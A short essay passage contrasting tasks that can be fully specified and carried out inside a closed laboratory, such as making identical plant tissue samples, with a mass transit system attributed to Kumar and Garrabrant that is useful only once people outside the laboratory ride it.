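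Other jobs are closer to copying strawberries, such as making a thousand identical samples of plant tissue for testing fertilisers. A laboratory could specify the samples with much the same formula and make them behind the same walls. The mass transit system that Kumar and Garrabrant imagine is at the other extreme, because its designers need to know where people want to go, how long they will wait and what frightens them on an empty platform at night, and the system is useful only once people outside the laboratory ride it.
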